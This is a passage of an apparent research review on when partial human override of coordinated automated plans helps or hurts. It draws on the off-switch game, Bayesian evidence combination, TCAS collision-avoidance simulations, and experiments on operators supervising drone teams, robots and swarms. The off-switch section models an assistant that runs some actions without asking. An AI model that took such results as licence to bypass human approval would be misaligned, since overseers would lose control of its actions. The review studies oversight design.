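*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines the more general problem in which the human and the machine each know something the other does not. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. Each version is equally likely, for both the computer and the code. Matching code has a payoff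 of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails on the new system without crashing it, for a payoff of −1.

If the assistant always asks, the person's best rule is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person follows the same rule, but it no longer blocks old code on the old system, where that code works. If one of them could tell the other everything, they would run only code that matches the system and average 2.

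Garber and colleagues also considered a person who ignores what the assistant's request reveals and judges the action only on what they can see. Giving this person more information can make the result worse. If the assistant can communicate fully, however, it can always defer to the person without making the result worse. The game has only one action, but the lesson also applies to a reviewer who sees one part of a joint plan. More detail about that part is a poor substitute for knowing what the other parts will do.

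### When the person's information is not new

The case for override usually rests on the person knowing something the machine does not, but people can be wrong about whether they do. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses an overlap coefficient to measure the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The benefit of giving someone the AI's advice equals the value of the new evidence in it, minus a penalty for weighing the advice badly.

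Suppose a person has to estimate an unknown number, and the penalty is the squared error. Background knowledge, the person's own evidence and the AI's evidence each have a precision of 1, where precision is one divided by the variance. The person and the AI would each have an expected squared error of 0.5 alone. Now suppose the two bodies of evidence overlap by 85%, but the person treats them as independent and gives each of them, and the background knowledge, a weight of one third. This counts the shared evidence twice and raises the expected squared error to 0.522, which is worse than either the person or the AI would do alone.

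Correct weighing would raise the weight on background knowledge to 48% and reduce the error to 0.481. Used correctly, the new evidence would therefore reduce the error by about 0.019, but the mistake in using it increased the error by about 0.042. With these precisions, the naive combination is worse than both whenever the overlap exceeds 75%. At 45% overlap, the same naive person has an error of 0.433, which is lower than both.

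Weighing the evidence correctly avoids this loss because repeated evidence gets no extra weight, and it does better than the AI alone as long as the person has any evidence the AI lacks. A supervisor who wants to reroute a drone because of a weather map should therefore first check whether the planning software has already used the map. If it has, the supervisor may disagree with the plan only because they are counting the weather twice.

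A person's confidence is a poor guide to when an override is right. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) covers yes-or-no judgements by two or more calibrated judges, meaning that events to which a judge gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. It proves that any fixed rule for combining the judges' probabilities will be less accurate than the worst judge in some settings, unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge. For example, suppose a person is 95% sure in each of 100 cases and is right in 95 of them. If the machine disagrees in only five cases, those may be the five in which the person is wrong.

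The theorem allows a judge to override only when completely certain, to catch obvious errors. Combining judgements can also work if the judges' errors are independent or if past data show how they are correlated. The exception for certainty is weaker in a joint plan, because a pilot may be certain that an instruction is wrong for their own aircraft without being certain that changing only that instruction will help.

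### Conditions that favour a partial override

In the trip example, the veto gained 8 by avoiding bad hotels and lost 12 by leaving the traveller stranded. A partial override should help when the gain in the part it changes exceeds the damage to the rest of the plan.

Overriding helps more when the human has information the system lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot with an exact model of what a human wants may lack a crucial fact and choose something the human knows to be disastrous. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes college advisers who learn things from students that an algorithm has no access to, and use them to choose better interventions. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of algorithm-assisted advising at Georgia State University estimated that about two thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on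 such context. But people with extra information also misjudge when to use it. *Discretion in the Loop* cites judges in Kentucky who were more likely to override low risk scores for Black defendants than for white ones.

Overriding part of a plan does less damage if that part is separable, meaning that changing it doesn't affect the value of the other parts. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) represents a plan as a graph of which actions depend on which. When one action fails, an agent must revisit every action that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Overriding an action that supports no others should be fairly safe, and software can check for this when it makes the plan. However, a graph of causal support may not show every dependence. When two aircraft maneuver to avoid a collision, neither move causes the other, but each is safe only if the other aircraft makes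 a compatible move.

If the part is not separable, the rest of the plan needs time to adapt. In the two-pump example with the doubled mismatch penalty, the operator's change to one pump cost 108, while the operator's full plan cost 72. If the software responds by setting the other pump to 6, the cost falls to 60, and the override is no longer worse than both full plans. In the trip example, the veto is worthwhile if the assistant can cancel the flight without charge more than a third of the time.

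The other parties can adapt to a change only if they notice it. *When the Plan Changes* (2026) presents a simulation in which agents receive delayed notices, and it tracks missed updates and work that has become obsolete. Constant replanning may not be necessary. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that replanned only when its partner behaved unexpectedly. In one setting it replanned twice per episode and scored 1,533, while agents with simpler triggers replanned 43 to 169 times and scored 1,480 to 1,510. Some of these agents scored higher in other settings, but none did so consistently.

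A fault shared by the whole automated plan also favours override, because there is less good coordination to lose. A robot whose model omits something important may make the same mistake in every action it chooses. In the earlier example, the machine's plan was worth 10, the person's 6 and each mixture 2. If a shared fault reduces the machine's plan to 0 and the other values stay the same, the interaction term falls from 12 to 2 and the gap between the plans grows from 4 to 6, so a mixture is no longer worse than both plans. Each further override now raises the expected result. Replacing the whole plan would still be best, at 6, so the case for a partial override is strongest when the person cannot reach the other parts.

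## Simulations: aircraft that follow or ignore collision-avoidance advice

In simulations of encounters between two aircraft with TCAS, if one crew follows its advice and the other does nothing, they keep most of the protection. This is less safe than both crews following the advice but safer than having no TCAS. If the other crew instead flies opposite to its advice, the result is probably worse than having no TCAS, although there is less evidence for this.

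### How TCAS chooses an advisory

A TCAS unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio once a second. The delay before a reply gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply contains its altitude (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*). A directional antenna gives a rough bearing. The software assumes both aircraft will continue in straight lines and estimates the time until they are closest. If it predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the crew hears "traffic, traffic", a warning to look for the other aircraft. An RA follows if the threat persists.

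To choose a direction, the software compares a climb with a descent. For each, it assumes that the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet per minute, and that the other aircraft keeps its present vertical speed. It selects the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest point, and then the mildest instruction that gives enough. In Kuchar and Drumm's example, an aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute can get the required 400 feet of separation by slowing its descent to 500 feet per minute, so it does not have to climb.

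If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units coordinate their directions over a data link. They can later strengthen an advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it. In version 7.0, which was used for most of the results below, each unit predicts its own aircraft's path as if the crew is following the advisory.

### What the European study found

Arino, Carpenter and colleagues estimated how much TCAS reduces collision risk in *Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe* (2002), part of EUROCONTROL's ACASA project. They collected 2,387 close encounters from British and French radar recordings and used them to build an encounter model, a set of probabilities for features such as altitude and whether each aircraft is climbing. Real aircraft seldom come close enough to test TCAS, so a program uses these probabilities to generate artificial encounters. It simulates each one without TCAS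 and then with it, and counts near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Researchers usually assume that one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

The risk ratio was 22.9% when an aircraft with TCAS met one without it, and 3.3% when both had TCAS and both pilots responded exactly as the software assumes. Of that 3.3%, 2.2 percentage points came from *induced* near-collisions, in which the aircraft would have missed each other without TCAS. For every 1,000 near-collisions without TCAS, about 33 would occur if both aircraft had it. TCAS would fail to prevent 11 of these and induce the other 22, some of them because of altimeter errors.

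The exact figures are uncertain. Two teams built the encounter model independently, and their results differed by about 50%. Risk ratios also depend heavily on how often near-collisions would happen without TCAS. Arino and colleagues set this rate at 3 per 10 million flight hours but wrote that they would not wish to defend the number.

These ratios also leave out much of what happens in a cockpit. Arino and colleagues therefore built an event tree, a diagram of 535 logic gates that combines the simulation results with estimated probabilities for other events, such as the pilot seeing the other aircraft or preferring a controller's instruction to the RA. They used it to calculate one pilot's risk as a share of the risk without TCAS on board, assuming all other pilots behave typically. That share is 45.8% for a pilot who ignores every RA, almost twice the 24.5% for a pilot who never ignores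 one but responds as imperfectly as everyone else. For a pilot who always responds perfectly, it is 13.2%.

A pilot who ignores every RA therefore still faces less than half the risk of flying without TCAS. But the event tree also counts the benefit of traffic warnings, which prompt pilots to look outside or call the controller. One has to simulate RAs alone to find out how much protection remains when only one aircraft manoeuvres.

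### When one crew does nothing

*Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, a 2006 conference paper by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, reported such simulations by several teams. Both aircraft had TCAS, but only one crew responded to its advisory. The other aircraft kept to the path set by the encounter model, which in some encounters happened to go against its advisory. The table shows risk ratios from MITRE, a non-profit research corporation, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

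| Team and encounter model | Both crews respond | One crew responds |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, US airspace | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| Lincoln Laboratory, European airspace | 2.0% | 23.1% |
| Lincoln Laboratory, ICAO standard model | 1.0% | 42.2% |

The risk ratio without TCAS is 100% by definition, and every mixture here falls below that, so none is worse than both having no TCAS and having both crews follow its advice. When one crew does not respond, the risk is 4 to 42 times as high as when both follow the advice, but the two aircraft still keep more than half of their protection.

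In Lincoln Laboratory's European simulations, 98% of the collision risk is removed when both crews respond, 76.9% when only one responds, and none when neither does. If a plan's value is the share of risk it removes, the interaction term is 98 + 0 − 76.9 − 76.9 = −55.8 percentage points. It is negative because one aircraft can usually get out of the way by itself, so the other's manoeuvre adds only about 21 points. Having one crew not respond could be worse than having neither respond only if the lone response increased the risk.

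The results vary enough to call for caution. A European team also ran the ICAO model with one silent crew and got a ratio of 11.0%, about a quarter of Lincoln Laboratory's figure. Zeitlin and colleagues do not explain the difference. But even the highest ratio is well below 100%.

It is less clear whether a silent crew with TCAS endangers the other aircraft more than a crew without TCAS would, as the CAA's guidance warns. In Lincoln Laboratory's European runs, the two cases were equal at 23.1%. With the ICAO model, the silent crew was worse, at 42.2% compared with 28.6%. The data link plausibly explains this, because a climb that one aircraft announces but never makes can rule out a climb for the other. But in the inputs that Arino and colleagues used, the silent crew with TCAS was less dangerous. When two aircraft were on a collision course and one crew responded promptly, the response failed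 4.2% of the time if the other aircraft had TCAS and a silent crew, but 9.2% if it had only an older type of transponder.

### When one crew flies the opposite way

None of the pilot models in the 2006 paper deliberately flies against the advisory. Arino and colleagues did include such a pilot in their event tree, and an annex lists the failure probabilities they used, which are enough to calculate a rough risk ratio. About 0.48% of encounters in the model would end in a near-collision without TCAS. The table applies the annex's probabilities to a million encounters in which one crew always responds promptly.

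| The other crew | Near-collisions not prevented | Near-collisions induced | Total | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds promptly | 54 | 66 | 120 | 2.5% |
| Responds slowly | 176 | 194 | 370 | 8% |
| Does nothing | 199 | 501 | 700 | 15% |
| Flies the opposite way | 1,759 | 16,660 | 18,419 | 386% |
| (No TCAS on either aircraft) | 4,766 | 0 | 4,766 | 100% |

When one crew does the opposite of what TCAS advises, there are nearly four times as many near-collisions as without TCAS, so the outcome is worse than if both crews followed the advice or neither had TCAS. About nine in ten of these near-collisions involve aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. TCAS issues many advisories in encounters that would have ended safely, and a wrong-way response can turn such an encounter into a collision.

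These numbers are approximate. The calculation gives 2.5% for two compliant crews, while Arino and colleagues reported 3.3%. Scaling up the induced near-collisions to match their result changes the ratios to about 10% for a slow crew, 21% for a silent one and 590% for one that flies the opposite way, but doesn't change any of the conclusions. A more serious concern is that the annex gives a wrong-way pilot the same failure probabilities whether the other aircraft has no TCAS, a silent crew or another wrong-way crew, which suggests a coarse model of this behaviour. A full simulation of wrong-way pilots, with a published risk ratio, would be much better evidence.

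The table also implies that if one crew always complied promptly and the other usually did, the pair would be worse off than without TCAS once the second crew flew opposite to the advice in more than about a quarter of encounters. Arino and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of responses go the wrong way, with 8% as a pessimistic value.

Only part of this harm comes from breaking a joint plan. The same inputs give a ratio of about 700% when a wrong-way pilot meets an aircraft with no TCAS and there is no joint plan. The pilot flies in the direction that TCAS rejected, which often leads toward the other aircraft. In these figures, the harm is smaller when the other aircraft has a crew that follows its TCAS advice.

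A loss of coordination is easier to see when the crew that departs from its RA follows a reasonable alternative. Arino and colleagues also estimated what happens when aircraft on a collision course receive instructions from a controller. If both crews follow their RAs, 1.1% of these encounters still end in a near-collision. If the pilot correctly follows the controller's avoiding instruction instead, 9.2% do. If one crew follows its RA while the other follows a controller's instruction that contradicts the RA, 36.9% do. This mixture is worse than either alternative because the two manoeuvres tend to cancel out, as in the example of the two airliners.

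That comparison fits the theory closely, but it may not be independent evidence. The annex gives the same 9.2% for a prompt TCAS response against an aircraft with an older transponder, and the same 36.9% when a crew that follows its advice meets one that manoeuvres the wrong way. The controller figures therefore look borrowed from these cases rather than produced by simulating controllers.

### When a crew responds late or too strongly

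A crew can also depart from the plan by obeying too slowly. Arino and colleagues used flight recordings to model a slow pilot who waits 9 seconds, accelerates at 0.1 g and reaches only 500 feet per minute. They simulated this response in a fleet where about 73% of aircraft carried TCAS. When every pilot responded this way, the risk ratio rose from 9.0% to 63.3%, which eliminated most of the benefit of TCAS but was still safer than not having it. Induced near-collisions made up more than half of the remaining risk.

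Kuchar and Drumm describe early simulations of the Global Hawk, a large military drone whose pilot receives advisories on the ground over a radio link. The risk increased sharply once the delay in responding exceeded 10 to 15 seconds. With long enough delays, TCAS could create more risk than it removed, even if the pilot fully obeyed it. One reason is that a crew may carry out a reversed advisory so late that it no longer fits the aircraft's motion.

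Responding more strongly than TCAS advised, by contrast, lowered the risk ratio. It was 6.3% when pilots reacted on time but climbed or descended at 3,700 feet per minute, compared with 9.0% when they followed the advice exactly. Arino and colleagues still advised against the stronger response because it increased the average deviation from the planned path from 189 to 453 feet. Larger deviations disrupt air traffic control and could bring the aircraft into conflict with a third one, which the simulation did not include.

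### Why version 7.0 was slow to reverse

If one crew is not complying, an obvious remedy is to reverse both advisories so that they match what the aircraft are already doing. Version 7.0 could do this, but Kuchar and Drumm list four conditions that had to hold:

- The reversal had to come from the aircraft with the lower transponder address.
- The software had to predict too little separation under the current advisory.
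- It had to predict enough separation under the reversed one.
- The aircraft had to be at least 100 feet apart vertically.

These conditions could block a reversal when it was most needed. Suppose A's crew descends against a climb advisory while B's crew obeys an instruction to descend. If A has the lower address, only A's unit can start the reversal. But that unit assumes the crew is about to climb, so it predicts enough separation and changes nothing. If B has the lower address, B's unit predicts a collision, but the aircraft are descending together and may stay within 100 feet of each other, which rules out a reversal. The 2002 collision over Überlingen exposed this problem.

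In version 7.1, the unit now compares its own aircraft's vertical speed with the advisory and, if the crew is not complying, predicts the aircraft's path from its actual motion. Version 7.1 also relaxes the 100-foot requirement. In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of encounters prone to this fault, it cut near-collisions by 46% overall, but by only 24% at the lowest altitudes. Advisories at those altitudes come just 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach, which leaves little time to detect that a crew is not complying.

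The improvement was smaller across ordinary encounters. When one crew did not respond, the risk ratio in Lincoln Laboratory's runs fell from 23.1% to 20.2% in the European model and from 42.2% to 32.0% in the ICAO model. Kuchar and Drumm also reported results for encounters in which one crew did not follow its advisory and the new logic made some difference. In these, the new logic increased vertical separation in 92% of cases, prevented a near-collision in 22% and caused one in 2%.

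The revised logic is very slightly worse than version 7.0 if every pilot complies. Zeitlin and colleagues put the break-even point at about 99% compliance. Below that level, keeping version 7.0 soon becomes about seven times as risky as replacing it, as measured by the near-collisions that only the other version would have prevented. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's theory of partial adherence would predict this pattern. The designers only needed the unit to check how the aircraft was moving. They did not need to know why a crew had departed from the advisory or what a controller had told the crew.

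### The advisory that crews misread

EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) describes another fault in version 7.0. The spoken advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but the wording did not make this clear, and some crews climbed or descended faster instead. Some cockpit displays made the mistake easier, because a pilot who needed only to climb less steeply could read the green band showing the target vertical speed as an instruction to climb.

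Over France in 2003, an Airbus A320 was climbing at about 3,300 feet per minute with clearance to 26,000 feet, while another A320 flew level at 27,000 feet. TCAS told the climbing crew to reduce their rate to 1,000 feet per minute, but they increased it to more than 6,000. They overshot their cleared altitude by 1,200 feet, and the aircraft passed 300 feet apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles apart horizontally. According to EUROCONTROL's simulations, if the crew had obeyed, they would have levelled off correctly and the other aircraft would not have received a resolution advisory. If they had received no advisory and kept to their clearance, they would have passed 1,000 feet below. On those assumptions, the crew's response left less vertical separation than either obeying the advisory or never receiving one.

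Version 7.1 replaces this advisory with "level off, level off". The new instruction may require a larger change in vertical speed than necessary, but it names a manoeuvre that crews already know.

EUROCONTROL had earlier estimated that the two faults together exposed aircraft with version 7.0 to a collision risk of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or one collision every three years in European airspace. The reversal problem accounted for 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ and the misread advisory for 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. The total was more than 25 times the rate considered tolerable for catastrophic equipment failures.

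That estimate rests on very few incidents. The frequency of the reversal problem came from two events at one airline, and Zeitlin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval whose upper end is about 30 times its lower end. In 2010, after finding two events of each type in 3.4 million flight hours of British and French traffic, EUROCONTROL lowered the estimate of the combined risk to 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one collision every seven and a half years, which was still about ten times the tolerable rate.

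The estimate may also include collisions that would have happened without TCAS, because the calculation does not compare each event with the same encounter without it. The estimate also fits poorly with the earlier European study. Arino and colleagues assumed 3 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour without TCAS and calculated that TCAS, as pilots then used it, reduced the risk to 29.9% of that, or about 9 × 10⁻⁹. This is only a third of the risk that EUROCONTROL first attributed to the two faults alone. At least one of these estimates must be substantially wrong, so the simulations are a better guide to which responses are dangerous than to how many collisions to expect.

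## Laboratory experiments: people supervising teams of machines

In several laboratory experiments, one person supervised a team of machines that shared an automated planner. These people decided for themselves when to follow the planner and what to change, whereas a simulated pilot ignores or reverses an advisory exactly as programmed. People who ignored the planner's prompts tended to do worse than people who worked with it, but the most successful operators also changed about 30% of its plans. None of these experiments clearly shows that mixing human and automated decisions does worse than either human decisions alone or automated decisions alone.

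### One operator and four vehicles

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied people supervising a simulated team of unmanned vehicles. The vehicles were a helicopter, a fixed-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. They had to search an area for moving targets, track the ones they found and destroy the hostile ones. Cummings, How and colleagues (2011) analysed the experiment further in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*.

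The vehicles divided the work among themselves by auction. Each vehicle chose the tasks that would add most to its own plan's score, and its bid for each task was the amount that task would add. The vehicles then compared bids, each task went to the highest bidder, and the process repeated until the assignment stopped changing. Planning for four vehicles and ten tasks took less than a second.

Operators decided which tasks went into the plan, but not which vehicle did each one. They also identified targets, approved every weapon launch and answered text messages. If they disliked the vehicles' search pattern, they could mark an area that needed more attention. The planner then reassigned the vehicles to fit in the new task, or rejected the task if there was too little time or fuel.

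When the planner had a better plan, a button flashed green, a sound played, and the operator could compare the new plan with the current one. The operator could accept the new plan, modify it or keep the current one. The software could produce an improved plan about every ten seconds, but the experimenters held plans back so that prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each of the 31 participants did a ten-minute session at each interval, in varying order.

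### Operators who followed the prompts

The researchers then sorted the participants with cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping data. Nine were "consenters", who reviewed the new plans when prompted. The other 22 were either "dissenters", who mostly ignored the prompts, or "mixed consenters", who followed some of them. The consenters performed significantly better than the other 22. Operators who collaborated with the planner also had a lower workload than those who ignored it (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*).

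The comparison doesn't show that following the machine only some of the time is the worst policy. Cummings, How and colleagues treat the 22 as a single group, so the mixed consenters could have done better than the dissenters, worse, or about the same. The mixed consenters would have to score below both other groups to show that inconsistency itself does harm.

The labels also describe when people reviewed plans, not whether they accepted them, so someone who opened every new plan and rewrote a third of them was still a consenter. Dissenters did not have full manual control, because when they ignored a prompt, the vehicles kept carrying out the last approved plan and could still swap tasks among themselves. Cummings, Clare and Hart found that operators who ignored the prompts and imposed rapid changes of their own increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

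Participants also sorted themselves into these groups. The experimenters controlled the prompt interval but did not randomly assign anyone to ignore the planner. The consenters had more video-game experience than average and no military experience, and the participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes to unmanned vehicles. People who are quick with a mouse may both keep up with the prompts and find more targets. If so, ordering a dissenter to answer every prompt would help less than the comparison suggests.

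### Comparison with a perfectly obedient operator

To find out what the planner could achieve without human changes, Cummings, How and colleagues had one person play an obedient operator in 27 further sessions, nine at each prompt interval. This person deferred to the planner almost completely, opening every new plan when prompted, accepting it unchanged (usually within half a second) and never adding a search task. The table compares these sessions with the nine consenters' sessions.

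| Measure | Consenters compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | More at every interval, by 20% to 50% |
| Time targets were successfully tracked | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

People helped with searching because they could look further ahead. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead and tended to search nearby. A person looking at the map could see a distant area that no vehicle had visited, or guess where a lost target had gone. Tracking depended on fast, precise calculation, which the planner already did well.

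The experiment had no arm with full manual control, but these nine people beat full deference, which rules out the worst result for them, a mixture that does worse than both full deference and manual control. That result can't be ruled out for the other 22, because the article doesn't compare them with the obedient operator. Leaving them out also makes human input look more valuable than it would be with a typical operator, since only the best performers are compared with the unaided planner.

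How operators made changes probably matters as much as their skill. When someone added a search task, the planner recalculated the whole assignment, so the other vehicles' plans accounted for the change. This is like resetting the second pump in the earlier example after the operator has turned down the first. Letting an operator take control of one vehicle while the other three kept their old tasks would be a much harder test of selective override.

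Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested a less direct form of human control. Thirty participants used versions of the same system, some of which let them change the planner's goals, for example by giving priority to finding new targets. This made no significant difference to overall performance or workload compared with a fixed set of goals. Operators who could choose only one goal at a time did better at individual goals such as finding targets, but some broke the rules of the mission, for instance by destroying a target without permission. Changing the goals keeps the vehicles coordinated, but they may then work together toward the wrong goal.

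### How often to interrupt

The obedient operator's vehicles searched more of the area when prompts came less often. Vehicles searched in their spare time, and longer gaps between plans gave them more spare time by delaying the release of other tasks. Some of the harm in these experiments may therefore have come from replanning too often, regardless of the quality of the new plans.

Clare and colleagues tested this with 29 people who had used the system before. Each did three 15-minute sessions that began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, but this time a dial let them choose any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions. The starting interval still strongly influenced how often prompts appeared. Sessions that began at 30 seconds averaged about 65 seconds between prompts, and those that began at 120 averaged about 102.

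Sessions that began with more frequent prompts had significantly lower system performance. This is better causal evidence than the comparison between consenters and the others, because the experimenters set the starting interval and every participant experienced all three intervals. However, Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, reported that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well, so the evidence doesn't simply favor leaving the machines alone.

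### Experiments that include manual control

An older experiment comes closer to finding a mixture worse than both. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, asked 12 people to supervise four simulated aircraft with 19 targets to destroy in half an hour. They randomly assigned three people to each of four levels of automation:

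- **Manual:** the software showed the mission schedule as a table.
- **Passive:** it showed the schedule as a visual timeline.
- **Active:** it also predicted periods of heavy workload on the timeline and recommended ways to relieve them.
- **Super active:** it armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

Each person did one session with 7 unexpected changes, such as a new target or a failed aircraft, and one with 13. In the busier session, the active group performed worst. Its score was significantly lower than the super active group's (p = 0.032). The gap between the active and manual groups was not significant and, with three people in each group, could easily be due to chance.

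Mitchell and colleagues also give an explanation that has little to do with incompatible instructions. The timeline and its predictions led people to try to improve the schedules of all four aircraft for the whole mission when they needed to deal with the next few minutes. Meanwhile, aircraft waited for orders. Much of this waiting occurred because the operator had not noticed that an aircraft needed attention, and delays of this kind correlated strongly with low scores.

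The aircraft flew themselves in every group, including the manual one. The highest level of automation had the best performance on several measures, but also more cases of aircraft destroying targets that operators had been ordered to spare.

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues ran a stronger comparison, with three experimental conditions, in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*. Each of 24 participants worked with a robot and a human assistant to fetch and assemble eight kits of Lego parts. The three could get in each other's way because only one worker at a time could use each of the two stations for fetching kits, and the team had to finish building each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

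Every participant tried all three ways of dividing the work, and the researchers balanced the order because people got faster with practice. In the first, the robot allocated every task; in the second, participants chose their own tasks and the robot allocated the rest; in the third, participants allocated everything. The averages, in seconds, were as follows.

| Who allocated the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
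|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
| The participant chose their own, the robot the rest | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |

Partial control was slower than full deference but faster than manual control, so it did not meet the test. Most of its advantage over manual control came from planning time. In assembly alone, the gap was 18 seconds, small next to the variation between participants (standard deviations of 84 and 115 seconds). The robot set the order of the tasks in all three conditions, so even the manual condition had some automated coordination.

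We should expect this intermediate result from the way the robot planned. Once participants had chosen their own tasks, the software looked for the best way to divide the rest. If it finds the best division and its time estimates are right, the result cannot be worse than if the same person had kept the same tasks and divided the rest themselves. The robot's software was near-optimal, so it came close to guaranteeing this, although participants could choose different tasks for themselves in the two arms. A strict test of selective override would have kept the robot's original instructions to itself and the assistant fixed and let participants change only their own.

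How people override may also depend on whom they think they are overriding. When participants chose their own tasks alongside the robot, they took on about 12% more work than the robot assigned them when it had full control. Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a human in the robot's role, who pretended to plan with pen and paper but used the same software. This time, participants took on about 11% less work than under full automated control. A mixture measured with one kind of partner may therefore poorly predict the mixture people would produce with another.

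The Lego result fell between the two baselines, as did the average in the 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Newer experiments don't change this pattern much. In the 2025 wildfire game described earlier, which had all three arms, the players who chose from the AI's short list beat both alternatives. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) studied people guiding a swarm that they could control only indirectly, through a helper robot. They either steered the robot themselves or directed it with more automated movements inspired by herding. The automated movements improved performance and reduced workload. The paper leaves for future research a system that lets users switch freely between the two, which would provide a mixed arm.

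### Swarms that need time to settle

A robot swarm coordinates without a central schedule. Each robot follows simple rules based on what its neighbours are doing, and the group gradually settles into a formation or a common direction. An operator can therefore do harm by giving the right command too early.

A robot swarm may perform better if its operator delays the next command, as Sycara (2016) explained in a lecture. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) named this effect *neglect benevolence* in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. Most studies of robots assume the opposite, that performance falls the longer an operator neglects the robots.

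Suppose ten robots are gathering at a meeting point. Nine have arrived, and the last is 20 metres behind them. All move at 1 metre per second and can pass commands to each other within 10 metres. The operator now wants the whole swarm at a site 60 metres further on.

If the operator gives the command immediately, the nine robots leave for the new site, but the tenth is out of range and continues to the old meeting point, so the swarm is following a mixture of two plans. If the operator notices after 20 seconds and calls the nine back, they come within range of the tenth at 30 seconds. The operator then repeats the command, and the whole swarm is at the new site after 90 seconds. If the operator had waited 10 seconds before giving the first command, all ten robots would have received it, and the last would have arrived after 80 seconds.

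Waiting can also help when every robot receives the command at once. Imagine a swarm 20 metres wide that is spreading out to 100 metres and closes 10% of the remaining gap each second. The operator decides that 60 metres would be better. If the operator sends the command immediately, the swarm takes 36 seconds to get within a metre of the new width, because its robots slow down as they approach it. If the operator waits 7 seconds, the faster movement toward 100 metres brings the swarm to about 62 metres, and it gets within a metre of the new width after 13 seconds in total. Waiting 20 seconds is too long, because the swarm spreads well past 60 metres and takes 53 seconds in total.

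Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, formally defined the effect and proved that it exists for a class of linear systems, in which the rates of change depend linearly on the current state and the input. They also gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to issue a command. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, points out that the algorithm is demanding to run because it must calculate how long the swarm would take to settle for commands given at different times. The survey suggests estimating the right moment from simpler signs, such as the time since the last command, how accurately the robots are heading in the intended direction and how closely they stay together.

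People can cope with this better than one might expect from the mathematics. Walker and colleagues had operators guide a swarm to find targets with a communication delay. The delay made the swarm harder to control, but a display that predicted its movement helped remove this effect. They also found evidence of neglect benevolence, which operators used to their advantage through two equally successful strategies. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on changing a swarm's shape in which people learned to approximate the best timing. Displays that showed the robots' progress toward agreement could improve performance.

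These results compare an early command with a later one. They don't establish that a badly timed command produces worse results than both no command and full manual control, and steering every robot in a large swarm by hand may not be realistic anyway. The amount of intervention also matters. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), a review of earlier swarm studies, describes an experiment in which swarms searching simple environments did best with no operator influence. In another, operators had to help swarms through obstacles and narrow passages, but performance fell when the operators exerted so much control that the automation never had a chance to work.

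## Experiments with teams of AI agents

There is very little direct evidence on what happens when people override some of the decisions made by a coordinated team of AI agents. A direct test would need a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents each have their own context and act in a shared environment. It would also need conditions for full deference, selective override and full manual control. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 each lack a multi-agent system or at least one of those conditions.

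Many experiments with teams of AI agents compare ways of intervening but lack a control arm in which nobody intervenes. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) compares two interfaces for editing a plan. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), people edited messages inside an agent team 24 times over eight sessions, often to find out what the agents would have done with a different plan. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) includes an arm of people working alone, but the overseers in the other arm watched a single agent rather than a team.

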